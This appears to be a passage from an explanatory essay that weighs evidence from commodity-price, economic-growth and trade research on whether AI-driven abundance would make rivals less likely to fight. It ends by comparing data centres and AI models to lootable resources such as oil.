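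In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) therefore held the weights fixed and reanalysed the same data, which cover 118 countries from 1957 to 2007. He found that a typical large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation over three years) reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30%. That is only 0.5–0.6 percentage points a year, because civil wars rarely start. The result was weaker when he used only each country's main farm export. Price changes for minerals, metals, oil and gas mostly had no significant effect on new wars, so his analysis supports the opportunity-cost effect but not the idea of the state as a prize.

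*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) reviews 46 natural experiments, in which outside events changed prices much as an experimenter might, and averages the results of the 37 with enough information. Across all commodities, price rises had no overall effect on conflict. But higher farm prices reduced it, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can mine with simple tools increased it.

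To illustrate the size of these effects, Blair and colleagues applied their averages to earlier studies of South America. A 116% rise in the price of oil would lead to about 16% more paramilitary attacks, and a 191% rise in the price of coffee to about 55% fewer. The coffee estimate is fragile, because the average effect of farm prices fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ from study to study.

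William O'Brochta's *A meta-analysis of natural resources and conflict* also found no overall relationship across 69 studies. But Blair and colleagues point out that he omitted the research on price changes and did not select studies by how well they could identify causes. Neither review provides much evidence about coups, for which Blair and colleagues found fewer than five suitable studies. This gap matters because a coup could let someone take control of an expansion without destroying it.

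#### Who can reach the wealth, and who gains from it

The effect of oil on conflict seems to depend on where the oil is. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries by Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, which found that higher oil prices made conflicts worse in countries with large onshore fields but reduced them in countries with large offshore fields. This is probably because rebels can tap a pipeline much more easily than they can hold a platform at sea, while the government receives revenue from both onshore and offshore oil. Similarly, Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner reported in 2015 that neighbouring states were more likely to fight if one of them had oil close to the border.

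Even when a good needs many workers, a rise in its price can cause violence if some people lose from it. In *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke found that higher food prices reduced fighting over territory in African food-producing areas but increased fighting over the harvest. They argue that farmers had more to lose by becoming soldiers, while people who had to buy food became poorer and took it from those who had it. According to IGC's *Food fights*, a summary of the research, higher prices increased both kinds of conflict in cities.

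Drexler's argument faces the same difficulty with workers whose wages AI would cut.

### Growth and tolerance

Windfalls pass within a few years, but steady growth might change how people treat each other. Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* that rising incomes make societies more open and democratic. He based this mainly on the history of large Western democracies, especially the United States since the Civil War. In a talk on the book, recorded in Carnegie Council's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), he said that growth also leads to generous support for the poor, and that stagnation and insecurity have the opposite effects.

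Friedman thinks people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with those around them. When most people live better than they used to, they care less about being ahead of others, so they resent a minority's progress less. In the earlier model of rank, growth would reduce β, the weight people give to relative position.

Friedman argues that tolerance depends on incomes continuing to rise, so even a very rich country could become less tolerant if its growth stopped. That is a problem for anyone who hopes abundance will keep the peace permanently, since growth must eventually slow. His theory gives more support to a temporary truce during the expansion, when rivals could agree on rules for the period afterwards.

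The best-known exception is the New Deal, a set of 1930s American reforms that Friedman admires but that came out of the Great Depression. *Moral consequences of economic growth* (2009), a blog review, suggests that unemployment, and the fear of it, explains his examples better than growth does. If so, fast growth from AI that also threatened people's jobs could make them less tolerant. In a review that shares the book's title, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, Wilkinson praises the range of Friedman's evidence but complains of "theoretical fragility". With only a few national histories, it is hard to separate the effects of growth from those of other changes, such as schooling, migration and wars.

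#### Family experience and zero-sum thinking

Surveys can test part of Friedman's idea on individuals. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 US residents whether one group's gains tend to come at another's expense, and about four generations of their family history. People whose families had moved up economically were less likely to see the world as zero-sum. The researchers also linked zero-sum thinking to immigration and to the enslavement of people's ancestors.

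This gives Drexler some support, because a person who believes that every gain is someone else's loss will not be persuaded by a larger total. But families have to experience the gains themselves. A grandmother's rise from farm labourer to teacher may make her grandchildren more hopeful about shared gains, whereas a rise in national output that goes mostly to shareholders may not.

The study cannot prove that upward mobility changes people's beliefs. Optimistic parents might take more opportunities and also teach their children that everyone can gain. Zero-sum beliefs can also be accurate, since slaveholders gained at the expense of the people they enslaved. Less zero-sum thinking would not move everyone towards one political party. Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum thinkers gave more support to redistribution and affirmative action, which the American left usually favours, but also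 to tighter limits on immigration, which the right usually favours.

### Do richer people argue more about morality?

Even if growth makes people more willing to share, it could leave them arguing about things they cannot share. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people who grow up in security take it for granted and give more weight to self-expression, belonging and quality of life, which he called *postmaterialist* values.

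His best-known survey question asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals:

- maintaining order
- giving people more say in government
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech.

Inglehart classed people who prioritized order and stable prices as materialists, and those who prioritized political participation and free speech as postmaterialists. In Western Europe around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the two groups were roughly equal in size among the youngest adults, who had grown up after the Second World War.

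The main criticism is that rising prices are the only economic problem the question lists, so someone who stops worrying about inflation and starts worrying about unemployment has to choose something else. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that this produced some of the apparent shift towards postmaterialism in the 1980s, when inflation fell and unemployment was high. Their objection weakens the evidence for change over time more than the evidence for the large gap between generations in 1970.

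Enke, Polborn and Wu, in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, reach a similar conclusion from American voters. In their model, people give more weight to their values, and less to their material interests, as their incomes rise. Suppose a policy that a voter believes is right would cost her $2,000 a year. On Drexler's logarithmic scale, she loses about 0.105 if she earns $20,000 but only 0.010 if she earns $200,000, so supporting the policy is a much smaller sacrifice when she is rich. If the policy instead takes 10% of her income, she loses 0.105 at both incomes. With logarithmic utility, becoming richer therefore makes the sacrifice smaller only if the policy's dollar cost rises more slowly than her income.

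Enke and colleagues report from two datasets that rich people with liberal moral views are considerably more likely to vote against their economic interests than poor people with conservative ones. Many of those rich voters support taxes that would cost them money, so generosity may be one of the values people act on when they are rich. That would make it easier to share the gains from AI. But a rich movement could also spend heavily on imposing its beliefs.

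The evidence has limits too. Richer Americans tend to be more educated and to live in different places from poorer Americans, and these differences could also affect how they vote. The American party system may be unusual. In a country with several left-wing and right-wing parties, a rich liberal might be able to vote for both her values and her income.

Americans became much richer between 1980 and 2020, but growth does not seem to have driven their values further apart overall. Using surveys from 81 countries over that period, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) found that polarization over values in the United States had stayed stable, while average differences between the parties had grown as people with similar values increasingly sorted into the same party.

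That sorting could still make compromise harder. De Kleer's *Different Values, Different Consequences* cites Jae-Hee Jung and Scott Clifford's finding that disagreement increases social polarization when people see the values at stake as matters of right and wrong. Abundance might therefore settle many disputes about wages and taxes while leaving people with more time and money for disputes about abortion, religion or the treatment of animals. Drexler's argument would then depend more on step 5, because he could no longer rely on people caring mostly about their material share.

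### Trade and the fear of losing it

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest could no longer make a modern nation richer, because a conquered country's wealth depended on credit and trade, which the invader would destroy. This is close to step 3 of Drexler's argument. Four years later Britain and Germany went to war, although each was among the other's most important customers.

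Angell had claimed that a great war would not pay, and the enormous losses on both sides of the First World War mostly proved him right. But the war happened even though everyone stood to lose from it. Drexler's argument similarly depends on leaders understanding what they would lose and acting on that understanding during a crisis.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that states that depend on trade stay peaceful while they expect it to continue, but may fight if they expect to lose it. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Copeland also argues that Germany's leaders in 1914 feared that they would be shut out of markets and raw materials, even though trade was still flourishing.

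Depending on a rival for trade can be dangerous. Suppose trade is worth 50 to a state if it continues and −50 if the state loses access, while a war to secure its own supplies is worth −20. The state should stay at peace if it thinks trade has more than a 30% chance of continuing. If the stakes were 1,000 in each direction and the war were still worth −20, the threshold would rise to 49%, so greater gains from trade would make the state harder to reassure. This assumes that war could replace what the state had lost; if no conquest could, greater dependence would make war less attractive as well.

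Copeland's account of 1914 is open to dispute. German generals worried a great deal about Russia's military growth, which would have given them a motive for an early war even if they had felt sure of their trade. This was the commitment problem described earlier, which richer trading partners could not solve. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu also argued in 2012 that 1914 was not a fair test of whether trade prevents war, because the crisis began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which were less closely tied by trade than the Western European powers.

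Statistical studies have not settled whether trade reduces conflict. In 1996 Katherine Barbieri found that close economic ties made military disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938, but in 1997 John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that trading partners had fewer of them during the Cold War. Researchers also struggle to separate cause and effect, because countries on good terms trade more.

France and Germany are a closer test of a tenfold expansion. Both are now more than ten times as rich per person as in 1870. They fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and none afterwards. Growing wealth may have helped, but so did American troops, a shared fear of the Soviet Union and democracy in West Germany. From 1952 the two countries also put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, partly so that neither could secretly prepare for another war. This came before most of their postwar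 growth, which fits Drexler's view that rivals need security as well as abundance.

### How closely these cases resemble AI

The cases differ in whether an attacker could seize the wealth, whether fighting would destroy it, and whether people saw it coming.

| Source of wealth | Could an attacker seize it? | Would fighting destroy it? | Did people foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in Colombia | Only partly, because many farms and workers share the income | Partly, because farmers need workers and safe roads | Mostly not |
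| Oil in Colombia | Yes, through pipelines, extortion and town budgets | Mostly not, because the oil stays underground | Mostly not |
| National growth | Only partly, because it depends on skills and cooperation | Much of it | Yes, but in small steps |
| Trade before 1914 | Land and mines, but not the trade itself | Much of it | Yes, though leaders disagreed about its future |
| Advanced AI | Computers and software, but they need power, parts and engineers | Possibly, depending on the kind of attack | Yes, though forecasts vary widely |

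AI looks more like oil than coffee in that a data centre employs few people, so most of the income could go to its owners. If AI also reduced wages, people would have less to lose by fighting and more to gain by seizing the machines. But if rulers could use machines for most of an army's work, the wages of potential recruits would matter much less, and we could learn little about the risk from research on Colombian farm workers.

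A data centre, like an offshore oil platform, is harder for a small armed group to exploit than an oil pipeline. The group would need electricity, cooling, spare chips and skilled staff, and the owner might be able to disable the machines remotely. A government or a successful coup leader might find a data centre much easier to seize, because they could also take over the power stations and staff.

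A trained AI model could be relatively easy to steal because thieves can copy its files. Blair and colleagues describe commodities as "lootable" if they have a high value for their weight, need little specialised equipment and are hard to defend, as with diamonds in a riverbed. A model has a high value for its weight, but a thief would need computing power to run it. The owner would also keep the original, so both sides could end up with the technology.

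Fighting might destroy less of the gains from AI than Drexler hopes. Bombing could wreck chip factories that take years to rebuild, but scientific knowledge and copies of software would probably survive. If so, rivals would be closer to the case in the two-party model where a larger total does not make them more restrained.

None of the price studies tests Drexler's condition that leaders see the windfall coming and plan around it, because most price changes surprise the people they affect. A large oil discovery is a closer parallel, since a country usually learns about the oil years before it receives much of the income. Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels found in 2014 that giant discoveries increased the incidence of internal armed conflict by about 5–8 percentage points, especially in countries with recent violence. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui found in 2013 that the link between oil wealth and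 new civil wars disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. The two studies measured different things, but neither found that the prospect of oil wealth made countries more peaceful.

These discoveries were also tiny compared with a thousandfold expansion, and most of the evidence on windfalls comes from civil wars in poor countries. Nuclear powers would have far more to lose by fighting than a paramilitary group does by raiding a pipeline. The studies therefore cannot rule out Drexler's prediction for very large gains, but anyone who makes it has to explain why rivals would respond differently to them.
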